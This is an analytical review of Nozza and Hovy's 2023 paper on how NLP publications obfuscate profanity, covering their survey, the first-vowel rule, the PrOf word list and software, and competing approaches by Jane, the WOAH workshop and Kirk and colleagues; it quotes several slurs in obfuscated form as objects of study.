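# Nozza and Hovy (2023) on obfuscating profanity in NLP publications

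## The paper and its survey of how profanity is printed

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds and studies computer systems that handle human language. Some NLP researchers work on hate speech, collecting and labelling abusive posts to train software to recognise similar ones. They usually want to show examples in their papers, and these contain slurs and swear words. Printing the words in full exposes every reader to the abuse, but hiding all or part of each word may leave some readers unable to tell what it was. In *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research*, Kirk, Birhane and colleagues (2022) described the safe presentation of such material as an unresolved issue in the field.

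In *The State of Profanity Obfuscation in Natural Language Processing Scientific Publications*, Nozza and Hovy (2023) took up one part of that issue, the printing of individual offensive words. Debora Nozza and Dirk Hovy both work at Bocconi University in Milan. They posted a preprint in October 2022 and published the final version in July 2023, in the *Findings* volume of the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in Toronto. They presented it at the meeting as a virtual poster. The paper first surveys how NLP authors print profanity. Nozza and Hovy then argue for a common standard that hides only the first vowel, and offer a word list with software, PrOf, to apply it.

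Nozza and Hovy define profanity as any word with highly offensive or vulgar connotations, including both ordinary swearing and slurs, which insult people as members of a group. They acknowledge that readers differ in what offends them and that some words are much worse than others. For example, people often accept f\*ck in settings where they would not accept the n-word. Obfuscation means replacing one or more letters of an offensive word with a symbol, so that "damn" becomes d\*mn or d\*\*n.

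It also matters whether a writer is using a word or mentioning it. A driver who shouts "idiot" at a cyclist uses the word, while a linguist who writes that "idiot" comes from Greek only mentions it. A hate speech paper that quotes an abusive tweet mentions the words in it, and academic readers will normally take the quotation that way. Nozza and Hovy, who cite the linguist Roman Jakobson on this point, do not think the distinction solves the problem. Papers in an open archive also reach people outside the field and may end up in the training data of language models, where nobody can count on the context to show that the words are only being mentioned.

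### How the survey worked

Nozza and Hovy searched the 2021 proceedings in the ACL Anthology, an open archive of papers from ACL conferences and related venues. They give figures for four venues: the main ACL conference, its European counterpart EACL, the conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP), and the Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms (WOAH), which has its own policy on printing offensive examples. They looked for the characters "\*" and "#". Where a venue's proceedings were not available as a single file, they checked papers individually for mentions of "abuse", "hate", "offensive" or "toxic" in the title or abstract. For each paper that contained a profanity, they noted whether it included a warning to readers and which languages the offensive examples came from.

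Nozza and Hovy report that authors always obfuscate with the asterisk, but this finding is limited because the only other symbol they searched for was the hash. The search could easily have missed an author who wrote d-mn or d@mn, or who replaced the whole word with a label. The keyword filter could also miss a paper on another subject, such as chatbots, that prints a few swear words but has none of the four keywords in its title or abstract.

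Nozza and Hovy also do not explain how they found papers that hide nothing, which a search for asterisks would not obviously turn up. Some may have come up by accident. *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection* (Nozza, 2021), for example, censors no words, but it uses asterisks in its results tables to mark statistical significance, and it quotes hashtags. Others perhaps came from the keyword search, or Nozza and Hovy already knew them. In any case, their list of papers that print profanity in full gives only a minimum count, and nobody can calculate a rate from it.

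### Which letters, and which words

Nozza and Hovy found no shared practice among papers that obfuscate profanity. Five of the works they cite hide the first vowel, and four hide two letters, as in f\*\*king. One hides the first letter, and another five use other patterns. Nozza and Hovy describe hiding vowels as the most common practice but publish no tally of patterns. Even that practice allows variation, since "bugger" could become b\*gger, bugg\*r or b\*gg\*r.

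Some authors hide so many letters that readers can't identify the words. A paper by Jingfei Du and colleagues contains the phrase "All you n\* and s\*", from which a reader can learn little more than that two groups were insulted. Other papers are inconsistent. Two of them, by Emily Sheng and colleagues and by Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, hide almost every letter of some words and few letters of others (f\*\*\* next to a\*\*hole). Semiu Salawu and colleagues printed the same word as both p\*ssy and pu\*\*y. Readers may take these for different words, and the second could also be "putty".

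Two WOAH papers also contain typing errors, with the asterisk next to the vowel instead of replacing it, as if someone had written cr\*ap for "crap". A native speaker will probably recognize the word at once, but someone who learned English at school may think it is a longer word they don't know.

Authors also disagree about which words need hiding. Two of the papers put asterisks in words such as "dumb" and "queer", which are not vulgar but can serve as insults. Five others hide some profanities and leave others alone, so a racial slur may lose most of its letters while wh\*re appears in full. This disagreement is harder to fix than the spelling, because even with a convention about which vowels to replace, authors would still have to decide whether "queer" in a given sentence is an insult.

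The most frequent hidden words were f\*ck (20), n\*gga (14), b\*tch (13) and f\*cking (9), followed by f\*g, n\*gger and sh\*t with 8 each and sl\*t with 7. Five of the eight are words for Black people, gay people or women, as expected in research on hate speech. Nozza and Hovy list them all with the first vowel replaced, apparently regardless of how they appeared in the original papers, so the counts show which hidden words come up in NLP papers but not how they were hidden.

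### Papers that hide nothing, and papers that warn

Nozza and Hovy name 17 works that print profanities without obfuscation, including Nozza's own 2021 paper. They quote lines from four of the others, adding asterisks missing from the originals. Three of the 17 appeared at WOAH, although WOAH had asked authors in its 2021 call for papers, *Fifth Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms*, to follow its submission policies. The workshop's undated policy on offensive examples calls for asterisks in all slurs and swear words. If it already applied in 2021, a written rule at a specialist venue was not enough to produce uniform practice.

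Profanity also appears in images. Research on hateful memes has to show memes, and the text is part of the image. Several authors reproduced such images unaltered and put a warning on the paper's first page. Nozza and Hovy also found three papers that printed profanities in full in figures the authors had made themselves, where they could easily have added asterisks.

A content warning, which Nozza and Hovy call a "disclaimer", is a notice that a paper contains offensive material. They report that fewer than 20% of papers carried one. It appeared before the abstract, after it, in a footnote on the first page, or under the table of offensive examples, where readers may see the examples before the warning.

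Nozza and Hovy seem to have been generous about what counts as a warning. They list Nozza's 2021 paper among those with a warning in a first-page footnote. The only footnote on that page, attached to a sentence containing two uncensored profanities, explains why Nozza left such words uncensored but doesn't warn readers about offensive content. If other cases were like this one, the share of papers with a warning that could help a reader was lower still.

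According to the survey, most papers that warn readers do not obfuscate anything, which would make sense if authors treat warnings and obfuscation as substitutes. The named examples only weakly support the survey's claim. Of the seven works that Nozza and Hovy cite for the placement of warnings, four print profanities in full and three obfuscate them. When the papers they cite for warnings about images are included, at least five of the eleven obfuscate. These examples are not the whole sample, so they do not refute the claim, but the paper contains no figures that would confirm it.

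### English and other languages

Nozza and Hovy report in their abstract that authors usually obfuscate profanity in English but not in other languages. They recorded the languages of the offensive examples in each paper but publish no counts by language, so readers cannot tell how many papers with examples in, say, Italian or Portuguese the comparison includes.

There may not have been many papers on languages other than English. The 2021 workshop programme had one panel on resources for non-English languages, with three papers, on Dutch, Nepali and European Portuguese. The Portuguese paper is among the 17 that print profanity in full. The Nepali paper avoids the choice by using examples without profanity.

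Going by titles and abstracts, at least four of the 17 papers deal with languages other than English. Nozza's covers Italian and Spanish. Paula Fortuna and colleagues compiled the Portuguese word list, and Marcos Zampieri and colleagues reported on a multilingual competition. Vanessa Hahn and colleagues work with German, French and Arabic alongside English, according to the abstracts in WOAH (2021). That fits the claim, but all four lines that Nozza and Hovy quote from uncensored papers are in English, so authors print English profanities in full as well.

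Nozza and Hovy offer a potential explanation, which is that research is centred on English, so the papers' authors may have found profanities in other languages less hurtful. Their paper cites studies in which taboo words provoke a weaker reaction in a second language than in a first.

Nozza's own paper suggests a different motive. Nozza tested whether software trained to detect hate speech in one language can detect it in another, and found that it often fails on hate speech against women. Italian and Spanish speakers use certain insults to women as all-purpose oaths, much as an English speaker might say "bloody hell", and a model with no training in the language treats them as literal insults. One such oath appeared in 276 Italian tweets, none of them misogynistic, and the model consistently misclassified them. It would be hard to report this result without naming the oath. In the footnote,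 Nozza says the words are uncensored "to ensure non-native speaker understanding", a reason that concerns readability rather than how much the words hurt. This is only one author's reason, and others may have had none, but it is the one case in which a co-author of the survey had stated a motive in print, and it does not match the guess in the survey.

### What the figure of 150 counts

Nozza and Hovy write in the abstract that they surveyed 150 ACL papers, and in the introduction they refer to 150 publications from 2021 that report profanities. The only breakdown is a small table with a figure for each of the four venues. The figures add up to 150, but Nozza and Hovy label them both as counts of papers and as counts of profanities. The table's caption is "Statistics of papers using obfuscation", while the column heading is "# obfuscated profanities", and in the text they refer to the same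 figures as each conference's profanity count.

The table below compares their figures with a tally of the works they name as hiding at least one word. The tally for EMNLP includes papers from the conference's *Findings* volume.

| Venue, 2021 | Figure in Nozza and Hovy's table | Named works that hide at least one word |
|---|---|---|
| ACL | 67 | 8 |
| EACL | 15 | 3 |
| EMNLP | 11 | 4 |
| WOAH | 57 | 6 |
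| NAACL | no row | 7 |
| Total | 150 | 28 |

The WOAH figure decides which label is right, because 57 must be a count of words. The Anthology's venue page, *Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms (WOAH)*, lists 25 papers for 2021, but one of the 25 entries in the bibliographic record for WOAH (2021) is the volume itself, which leaves 24 papers. In the front matter of the proceedings, WOAH's *The 5th Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms* (2021), the organisers also report selecting 24 of 48 submissions. So 57 is more than the number of papers submitted, let alone accepted. Nozza sat on the programme committee that year and is unlikely to have been mistaken about the workshop's size.

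The list of frequent words fits this reading. The eight most common add up to 87, which leaves 63 for the rest. The English word list that Nozza and Hovy drew from the survey has 37 distinct terms, so the other 29 would average about two each, which is plausible for the less frequent words. Nozza and Hovy do not explain whether they count a word that recurs within a paper once or every time.

"150 papers", which also appears in the preprint's abstract, is therefore almost certainly a mistake for 150 hidden words. Nozza and Hovy could have read exactly 150 papers and also found exactly 150 hidden words, but that would be quite a coincidence. The true number of papers is unknown. Nozza and Hovy name 49 works in describing current practice, counting those that obfuscate, those that do not and a few cited only for images or for avoiding profanity. Elsewhere they say their word list covers the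 profanities in about 3,000 papers, presumably everything in the proceedings they searched.

This matters most for the finding that fewer than 20% of papers carry content warnings. That would be fewer than 30 papers out of 150, but if the 150 are words, the percentage has no known base. Nozza and Hovy cite 11 works with some kind of warning, so they must have looked at more than 55 papers for the share to be under 20%, but there is no basis for a closer estimate. The observations about inconsistent spelling are more secure because they rest on named papers that anyone can open, and they don't depend on the sample size.

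It is also unclear which venues the table covers. Seven of the 28 named works that obfuscate profanities come from NAACL 2021, the conference of the ACL's North American chapter, which has no row in the table. Two of the 17 works that print profanities in full also come from venues outside the table. One is from BlackboxNLP, a 2021 workshop on interpreting neural networks, and the other is from SemEval-2020, a competition held the year before the survey period. Unless Nozza and Hovy counted the NAACL papers in another row, 150 is too low even as a count of the hidden words in the papers they discuss.

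## The case for obfuscating profanities, and the PrOf tool

Nozza and Hovy begin by arguing that researchers have a duty to report their material accurately, however unpleasant, and to show hate speech as severe as it is. If an author replaces a tweet with the phrase "a sexist insult", readers cannot judge how hostile the tweet was. Nozza and Hovy cite a 2014 article by Emma Jane on online misogyny for the view that euphemisms and generic descriptions cannot convey hostility. They apply the same reasoning to papers that use only examples without profanity, such as the Nepali one.

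A researcher who quotes a slur also writes it, and Nozza and Hovy conclude that reporting on hateful language "is almost equivalent to producing it". Each quotation adds a copy to the open web, where it may become training data for language models and readers from outside the field may not recognize it as a quotation.

A content warning leaves these readers to choose between reading the slurs and skipping the paper. Someone who works on hate speech detection, or would like to, misses part of the field by skipping it. Nozza and Hovy argue that a dislike of reading slurs should not exclude anyone from the research. They call it "cruel and insensitive at best" to disregard such feelings, especially those of abuse victims and members of the targeted groups. They also cite studies in which taboo words heighten emotional arousal, and a paper by Bertie Vidgen and colleagues on vicarious trauma,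 the harm people can suffer from exposure to what others have gone through.

Nozza and Hovy's compromise is to obfuscate the word but keep it discernible. An asterisk preserves the word's shape, so readers can reconstruct it if they want to. Researchers also need to be able to recover the exact wording to run the same sentence through another classifier.

The compromise is meant to keep the word readable while sparing the reader. Nozza and Hovy accept that an obfuscated word still conveys a negative emotion, citing Jay Stout's dissertation on grawlixes, the strings of symbols that stand for swearing in comics. Preserving the hostility helps with accuracy but weakens the case that obfuscation protects readers. A fluent reader recognises d\*mn at a glance and may react much as they would to "damn". The argument about spread is stronger in one narrow respect, because the exact spelling no longer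 appears and a search for it will not match. Nozza and Hovy ran no experiments to test whether obfuscation reduces distress or spread in practice.

### The authors' objections to current practice

Nozza and Hovy, neither of whom is a native English speaker, both report having trouble with obfuscated words. They point out that schools don't teach profanity and that it changes faster than formal language, so even older native speakers may not recognise a new slur. Readers can't easily look up an obfuscated word, because they have to guess it before they can search for it, and their guesses stay in their search history. Some words also require cultural knowledge. Their example is c\*\*n, whose meaning is almost impossible to guess without knowing the history of racism in America.

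Nozza and Hovy have three further complaints from their survey: authors hide different letters of the same word, nobody has a clear definition of profanity, and authors tend not to obfuscate in languages other than English.

If authors adopted a shared standard, each word would have a single obfuscated form, which would solve the problem of varying styles. The standard would help less with decoding. A word is easier to recognize with one letter hidden than with three, but even one hidden letter can stop a learner from recognizing it. Nozza and Hovy say that p\*cker is difficult without advanced knowledge of English, and a learner could read it as "packer", "picker" or "pucker", yet their own rule produces this form. The rule also produces p\*rker, a Danish slur that they challenge English speakers to look up. In such cases readers need a dictionary of obfuscated words, and PrOf is meant to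 provide one. It can only help readers who have heard of it, and only with words on its list, which has no Danish.

The standard does not settle what counts as profanity. A list settles it for the words it includes, but authors would still have to judge borderline words such as "queer" case by case. PrOf covers four languages besides English, though authors would still have to choose to obfuscate profanities in them.

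### The first-vowel rule

The rule replaces only the first vowel of a word with an asterisk, so "damn" becomes d\*mn and "bugger" becomes b\*gger. Nozza and Hovy give little justification for choosing this letter, observing only that hiding vowels is already the most common practice and that it "hypothetically" keeps the meaning intelligible while suppressing the fewest characters. Hiding one consonant would suppress just as few, but the result is often harder to read. For example, da\*n could be "damn", "darn" or "dawn", while d\*mn leaves little doubt. The rule also keeps word endings visible, so a researcher studying who uses each word can still tell n\*gga from n\*gger.

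For compound words, authors hide the first vowel of the offensive part. Nozza and Hovy give the example femin\*zis. Applied mechanically, the basic rule would produce f\*minazis, which hides a vowel in the harmless part and leaves the offensive part fully visible. The exception is sensible, but someone has to decide which part is offensive. The makers of a list can do this in advance for the compounds they include, but German speakers form new compounds all the time, and authors have to decide for those themselves.

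### What PrOf contains and how the authors built it

PrOf is a table with one row per entry and five fields:

1. the profanity in full
2. its form with the first vowel hidden
3. the language
4. the part of speech
5. a link to a definition, usually in BabelNet, or in another resource if BabelNet has no suitable page

The English list has 50 entries but only 37 unique terms because the same word can have several rows. F\*ck, for instance, can be a noun, a verb or an adverb. Nozza and Hovy took these entries from the papers in their survey and used them as the seed for the other languages.

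Nozza and Hovy looked up each English profanity in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary network with about 23 million entries. Its current version covers 600 languages. BabelNet groups words into synsets, or "synonym sets", each of which holds the words for one meaning in many languages. A synset for a foolish person might contain "fool" and "idiot" in English and their French and German equivalents. They preferred BabelNet to a translation tool because translation would have returned only one exact equivalent per word, while languages differ in how many profanities they have for a target group such as women.

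The lookups returned far too many results. Some had a mainly innocent meaning, such as the Italian *avvitare* ("to screw in"), which can also refer to sex. Others were still in English or were meaningless literal translations. For example, "piece of tail" became *pezzo di coda*, which is not an Italian idiom.

To remove such results, Nozza and Hovy filtered the list with HurtLex, a lexicon of hateful words. Bassignana, Basile and Patti write in *Hurtlex* (2018) that they started from an Italian lexicon by the linguist Tullio De Mauro, organised in 17 categories. They expanded it through BabelNet and a similar resource, then used semi-automatic translation and expert annotation to extend it to other languages, more than 50 according to the University of Turin.

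Finally, native speakers of French, German, Italian and Spanish checked the results. They removed every term that was not an unambiguous profanity and added popular ones that were missing, about four each on average. The finished list has 203 entries (50 English, 48 Spanish, 44 French, 42 Italian and 19 German). Removing the English duplicates would leave 190 distinct words, or fewer if the other languages also have several rows for some words.

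This procedure has some weak points. Nozza and Hovy connect the decoding problem with the bias towards English in NLP, but they derived the other four lists from English profanities. A French insult with no counterpart among the 37 English terms could enter the French list only through a loose link in BabelNet or because a validator thought of it. HurtLex is only a partly independent check, since its makers also drew on BabelNet. The remaining check is the native-speaker validators, who were Nozza and Hovy's colleagues, aged 25 to 35, with experience in computational linguistics, and who received their instructions in a short conversation. Nozza and Hovy do not report how many validators there were or how often they disagreed.

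PrOf's list is also small, with fewer than 33 entries for German. *LDNOOBW V2*, a general collection of offensive words in many languages, has 685 entries for German, 1,710 for Italian and 4,056 for French. Many of the French entries are spelling variations, but 2,380 remain in a version that replaces leet letters (digits and symbols used in place of ordinary letters).

Nozza and Hovy could fairly answer that PrOf has a narrower purpose. They argue that a dictionary is feasible for scientific papers, in contrast to social media, where users keep inventing spellings such as sh1t to get past filters. They also say that PrOf covers all the profanities in about 3,000 published papers. That can't be true of every language, because PrOf has no Portuguese, and one of the papers in their survey is a Portuguese word list that prints profanities in full.

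### The software

Nozza and Hovy released PrOf as a web application and as a Python package whose licence permits free reuse. In the paper's preprint, *The State of Profanity Obfuscation in Natural Language Processing*, Nozza and Hovy (2022) demonstrate the package on two Spanish words, roughly "wh\*re" and "sh\*t". The user creates an obfuscator and enters both words in full, and it returns "p\*ta m\*erda", hiding only the first of the two neighbouring vowels in the second word. The package can also restore the full word from "m\*erda".

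The same example shows why the reverse step is useful. An Italian reader could mistake m\*erda for the Italian m\*rda with a misplaced asterisk, a misprint like cr\*ap. The table resolves the confusion because it stores the two forms separately.

Authors can also process a whole paper. In the preprint's example, a few lines of code read the paper's source file in LaTeX, a typesetting system common in NLP, obfuscate all the text and save the result as a new file. Authors should check the output, because the example makes no exception for references. The title of Jane's article contains a slur, which Nozza and Hovy print in full in their own bibliography. If the references were in the same file, the package might alter that title and make the article harder to find.

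The user does not specify a language in any of the printed examples, so the package presumably checks all five lists at once. That could cause trouble with words that are vulgar in one language and ordinary in another. For example, the French insult c\*n is spelled the same as the Italian and Spanish word for "with". If the French list includes the insult, the package would obfuscate "with" wherever it appears in an Italian or Spanish example.

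### Testing the design on difficult cases

Nozza and Hovy did not evaluate PrOf, either on texts or with readers. The tests below are an analysis of its design, not findings from their paper.

When a word begins with a vowel, the rule hides its first letter, which is usually a good clue to the word. "Arse" becomes \*rse and "idiot" becomes \*diot. The problem is worst for short words such as \*ss, which has only two letters left. An exception for initial vowels would help, but "arse" would then become ars\*, and the rule would be less simple. Authors would also need to know whether "y" counts as a vowel, since it is the only possible vowel in g\*p, a verb that means "to cheat" and is offensive to Roma people.

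The web application can miss words that are offensive only in context. Its sample sentence is a homophobic insult from one of the surveyed papers. In the preprint's screenshot, the application hides two slurs but leaves "fairy", which is also an insult to gay men in that sentence. A word list that included "fairy" would also put asterisks in harmless phrases such as "fairy tale".

Even a clear slur can serve very different purposes. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how language models moderate reclaimed slurs, sorts uses into eight contexts, including quotation, sarcasm, counter speech and discussion of the slur itself. Its annotators are also instructed to consider who the speaker is likely to be. PrOf uses only the spelling. An author can override it, but must then make the judgement that the standard was supposed to spare them. Hiding too much is also harmful. If someone describes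 themselves as queer and a researcher prints qu\*er or q\*eer, the asterisk marks that person's identity as an obscenity.

Obfuscating a borderline word can also make it look like a different one. "Butch" is sometimes used as an insult to lesbians, and the first-vowel rule would turn it into "b\*tch". Nearly every reader, and probably the package too, would decode that as "bitch".

**New slurs and disguised spellings.** PrOf cannot hide or reveal a word until someone adds it. This is a problem especially for slurs, because people coin new ones and alter old ones. *Policy Over Purpose* has a category for these changes, such as using a noun as a verb. PrOf will therefore probably lack the same recent slurs that Nozza and Hovy worry some readers won't recognise.

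The contrast between scientific papers and social media is also less sharp than Nozza and Hovy suggest, because hate speech papers quote social media. *BAN-PL* (2023), a dataset of banned posts from the Polish site Wykop.pl, contains many profanities that users had disguised to get past the site's filters. Some users also disguised words that are not vulgar. When a paper quotes such a post, readers cannot tell whether an asterisk came from the user or the researcher unless the researcher adds a note.

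The software that accompanies *BAN-PL* restores words more cautiously than PrOf. It compares the visible letters with a dictionary of profanities and lists candidate words. In the preprint's example, PrOf returns a single word, and Nozza and Hovy do not explain what happens when two profanities share an obfuscated form.

**Scripts without vowel letters.** All five languages in PrOf use the Latin alphabet. Arabic and Hebrew writers normally leave out short vowels, so the first vowel of a word may not be written. Hiding a consonant instead would make the word harder to recognize, since most words in these languages are built on a root of three consonants. Chinese characters do not spell out vowels either. The mild insult *bèndàn*, literally "stupid egg", has two characters, and hiding the first would leave only "egg".

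*Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) instead prints the Chinese terms, some of them offensive, with English glosses where possible. The glosses are only reading aids, because many of the terms lose their particular web usage in a literal translation. Still, they help readers decode the terms on the page, whereas readers must look elsewhere for PrOf's definitions. Authors could combine the two approaches by printing an obfuscated word with a short gloss, at least for readers who speak other languages.

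### Content warnings and images

Nozza and Hovy recommend an italicised content warning at the end of the abstract, even when the paper obfuscates its profanities. This follows from their concession that an obfuscated insult still conveys hostility. A fixed position would also keep the warning from appearing after the examples.

Nozza and Hovy's own paper has a warning directly after the abstract, because it prints several profanities in full to explain how authors hide them. The ACL Anthology's record reproduces the abstract but not the warning. People who find the paper through such a record see the warning only when they open the paper, which is early enough in this case but would be too late if the abstract contained a slur.

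Nozza and Hovy say that authors should obfuscate profanities in figures they make themselves, but may reproduce images from the internet unaltered if they put a warning on the first page. They give no reason for treating the two differently. Altering a meme would change the evidence, but so would altering a tweet, and a slur in a meme is no less unpleasant to read. The exception for internet images seems to be a concession to convenience and existing practice.

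### Stated limitations and the plan for growth

Nozza and Hovy attribute readers' differing sensitivities to culture, social and religious background, and other factors. The rule doesn't adjust for these differences or for a word's severity, so it obscures one letter in the worst racial slur, just as it does in "damn".

Nozza and Hovy also acknowledge that PrOf covers only a limited set of words in the languages they speak. They propose to expand it through crowdsourcing, with researchers submitting the profanities in their own papers to the project's online repository, which Nozza and Hovy promise to maintain. PrOf can gain new slurs and languages only through these submissions.

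There is little sign that the plan has worked. The totals for all five languages are the same in the October 2022 preprint and the July 2023 publication. In April 2024, the *Publications* page on Nozza's personal website linked to the paper's code but listed no later paper about PrOf. Researchers could have added entries to the repository without publishing a paper about it, so it may have grown beyond 203 entries.

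## The alternatives: print words in full, or leave them out

An author can print more of an abusive post than Nozza and Hovy's first-vowel rule recommends, or less. Emma Jane, who studies online misogyny at the University of New South Wales, argues for printing all of it. WOAH's organisers and Kirk and colleagues would print less than the rule does, for partly different reasons.

### Printing the abuse in full

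In a 2014 article subtitled "Speaking the Unspeakable about Online Misogyny", Emma Jane argues that scholars must discuss such abuse, which she calls "e-bile", "in its unexpurgated entirety". She thinks polite descriptions conceal how hostile it is and make it easier to overlook as a social and political problem. Jane worked in the media for nearly 25 years before becoming an academic, according to her UNSW staff profile. She received some of the messages she analyses as a journalist.

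Jane restated the case in 2015 in an article for The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. Sceptics often tell her that the abuse surely can't be that bad, and words like "unpleasant" or "in bad taste" do nothing to correct them. So, after a content warning, she compares a sentence reporting that women online are receiving rape threats with one that also quotes a threat. Both are accurate, but only the second gives any idea of what the women had to read.

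Middlebury College reproduces part of the 2014 article's conclusion on a course page. There Jane gives six reasons for scholars to confront e-bile:

1. It has become a dominant tone of internet discussion.
2. It tends to generate more of itself.
3. People would probably not accept it in other public settings.
4. It causes suffering and probably makes the internet less inclusive.
5. It reveals how many people still hold misogynist views.
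6. Scholars have paid it too little attention.

These are mostly reasons to study the abuse, and a researcher could accept all six and still print asterisks.

Jane also suggests that the senders probably benefit when other people consider their words too abhorrent to repeat, an argument that bears more directly on asterisks. ALEXANDRIADAVIS (2017) objects in *‘Back to the kitchen, c\*nt’*, a response on a University of British Columbia blog, that senders may enjoy wide exposure too, and asks how researchers can avoid making a spectacle of the victims. The blogger agrees with much of Jane's article but admits to cutting the last line of a message that Jane had printed.

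Nozza and Hovy accept Jane's premise and borrow the phrase "unexpurgated entirety", but they recommend asterisks, which are a form of expurgation. Taken literally, the two positions contradict each other. But Jane mainly objects to euphemisms and generic descriptions, and a word with one hidden letter is neither.

The threat that Jane (2015) quotes is 27 words long, including five profanities. The first-vowel rule would replace five letters and leave the other 22 words unchanged, including the claim that the woman is worthless except as a body to use. A reader who can decode the five words would still see nearly all of the hostility. Jane's article gives a documentary's title as "Get The F— Out", though that may have been the film-maker's or an editor's choice.

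Hiding one letter therefore addresses most of Jane's concern, at least for fluent readers. It doesn't address her point about the senders, because an asterisk still marks a word as too abhorrent to print. It also doesn't always soften the message for readers. One abusive line that Nozza and Hovy quote calls for someone to rape a woman. They hide the vowel in the verb, which is neither vulgar nor a slur, and the line is just as threatening.

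### The WOAH policy

WOAH's organisers give two reasons for their policy on offensive examples. The first is that needless abusive language should not stop people who don't want to read it from taking part in the research. The second is that authors can usually obfuscate or remove abusive examples without making the research worse. Nozza and Hovy make the first argument in nearly the same words and link to the policy in a footnote. The second argument is harder to reconcile with their view that scholars must report hate speech at its full severity.

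The policy is undated, but the organisers cite a 2019 paper in it, and Nozza and Hovy linked to it in their October 2022 preprint. The organisers must have written it between 2019 and October 2022, although they may have revised it since.

The organisers recommend that authors generally write synthetic posts instead of quoting social media posts verbatim. The synthetic posts should keep the syntax, vocabulary, aggression and meaning of the originals. The main reason is privacy, since anyone can paste a quoted sentence into a search engine and may find the person who posted it. Hiding a vowel offers little protection because the rest of the sentence remains searchable. The organisers allow an exception if the user consents to publication, but they still ask authors to consider whether they need the original.

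The organisers acknowledge that researchers might, deliberately or not, invent posts that suit their findings. They suggest asking colleagues to check the invented posts. A colleague can judge whether a post sounds plausible, but would need to see the originals to know whether it is typical of them.

Synthetic posts also can't serve Jane's purpose in giving examples, because a sceptic who doubts that women receive such messages has no reason to believe one that a researcher made up. Social Science Space (2016) published Jane's account of a program she built to show that the parts of abusive messages are interchangeable. It cuts up and recombines hundreds of real messages, and can produce 80 billion new ones. Each fragment comes from real abuse, but the combined message need not match anything a particular person sent. NLP authors could adapt the method, provided the fragments were too short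 to trace.

Nozza and Hovy do not discuss synthetic posts, but their point about replication partly applies. Other researchers could run a synthetic post through a classifier but could not check how the classifier handled the original post.

**The middle-letter rule.** When authors print slurs and swear words, the organisers want them to replace the middle letters with asterisks, as in F\*\*k and B\*\*\*h. Authors can choose which words to obfuscate, but the organisers ask that readers still be able to recognise the original. These requirements often conflict, because a word reduced to its first and last letters can match many others. The table compares the two rules on some mild words.

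| Word | First-vowel rule | Other words that fit | Middle-letter rule | Other words that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| damn | d\*mn | none in common use | d\*\*n | down, dawn, darn |
| crap | cr\*p | crop | c\*\*p | chip, clap, camp |
| bugger | b\*gger | bigger | b\*\*\*\*r | butter, banker, barber |
| idiot | \*diot | none in common use | i\*\*\*t | input, inlet, inept |

Context will rule out most of these, but not all. If an author applied the middle-letter rule to the offensive part of femin\*zis, the result would be femin\*\*\*s, which could also stand for "feminists". Either word could fit the same sentence, so a reader could easily mistake the insult for the neutral word.

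The organisers' examples are not quite consistent either. They include C\*ck, which hides one letter, while F\*\*k hides two. They may have hidden only one to keep the word discernible, since C\*\*k could also be "cook" or "cork".

The middle-letter rule has some advantages. It never hides the first letter, and nobody has to decide whether "y" is a vowel. It also hides more of the word, which suits an author who would rather make some readers guess than show all of them a nearly complete slur. Nozza and Hovy don't argue against the rule, and mention only that specific venues have set standards and that the solutions are not consistent. An author who prepares a WOAH paper with PrOf would break the workshop's rule for most words of four or more letters, because PrOf's table stores only first-vowel forms.

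The organisers also warn against printing too many examples, particularly in papers that present new dictionaries or keyword lists. PrOf is this kind of resource. In the paper, Nozza and Hovy list only the eight most frequent words, all obfuscated, and leave the full table to the software. The policy covers the workshop's own publications, so it would not apply to a separate repository or to a paper in *Findings*.

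PrOf is meant to help authors publish fewer profanities, but its own table puts about 190 of them on the open web in full. Readers are unlikely to come across the table by accident, but a program that collects training data might. Nozza and Hovy do not discuss this trade-off.

Nozza has co-organised WOAH, and Nozza and Hovy presented their paper in its 2023 programme. They were well placed to explain why the field should adopt a different rule from the workshop's, but unfortunately they didn't.

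### Kirk and colleagues: placeholders, distance and HarmCheck

Kirk and colleagues consider harmful text more broadly, including misinformation and stereotypes. They name three groups it can harm: the people represented in the data, the people who work with it, and the people who read or review the research. Nozza and Hovy concentrate on readers, including abuse victims and members of targeted groups who might come across a slur in a paper.

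Kirk and colleagues argue that a paper can also harm people who never read it. Researchers who collect mostly negative portrayals of a group and repeat them without comment may entrench stereotypes. Researchers from a different background may also start to treat abuse as abstract material, a risk that Kirk and colleagues call "dehumanisation-by-datafication". Replacing a vowel with an asterisk does not reduce either problem.

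In their view, the safest course is to print no harmful examples, but they accept that authors sometimes need them to explain a method or a problem. For these cases they propose four steps, based on journalistic practice:

- Preview: authors put a clear warning at least a page before any example and keep harmful content off the first page.
- Distance: they use as few examples as possible and make it obvious that the words are not their own. They can print examples in grey, highlight them or lay a watermark over them. They can also replace slurs and the names of groups with placeholders, as in "that [IDENTITY] is a [SLUR]".
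- Disclaim: they correct false claims next to the quotation and, where privacy allows, say where it came from. This step matters most for misinformation.
- Respect: they try to take the perspective of the people in the data, avoid pejorative names for groups, and remove usernames and other identifying details.

Visual distance, such as a watermark or grey type, distinguishes quoting a word from using it more directly than an asterisk does, since people also put asterisks in their own swearing. A watermark shows even a careless reader that the author is quoting, which helps protect the author from having the quotation mistaken for their opinion. But watermarks and grey type may disappear when someone copies the text or a program extracts it for training data. An asterisk or a placeholder survives because it is part of the text.

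Nozza and Hovy's paper does not meet the standard for previews, because its warning shares a page with a table of four abusive lines. Kirk and colleagues put their warning on the second page, and the first obfuscated slur appears on the third.

Placeholders such as [SLUR] show the structure of a sentence and some of its meaning without repeating an insult to a particular group. They work well when the exact word doesn't matter, for instance when researchers insert the names of many groups into one test sentence. Readers also don't have to decode them, so a learner of English understands them as well as a native speaker does.

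The drawback of placeholders is that [SLUR] covers everything from a mild insult to the worst racial abuse, and [IDENTITY] hides who the target was. Nozza and Hovy do not discuss placeholders, but their arguments about severity and replication are strong reasons against using them. Researchers cannot run "[SLUR]" through a classifier and expect the result that the original word produced. A placeholder also would not have worked in Nozza's study of Italian and Spanish profanity.

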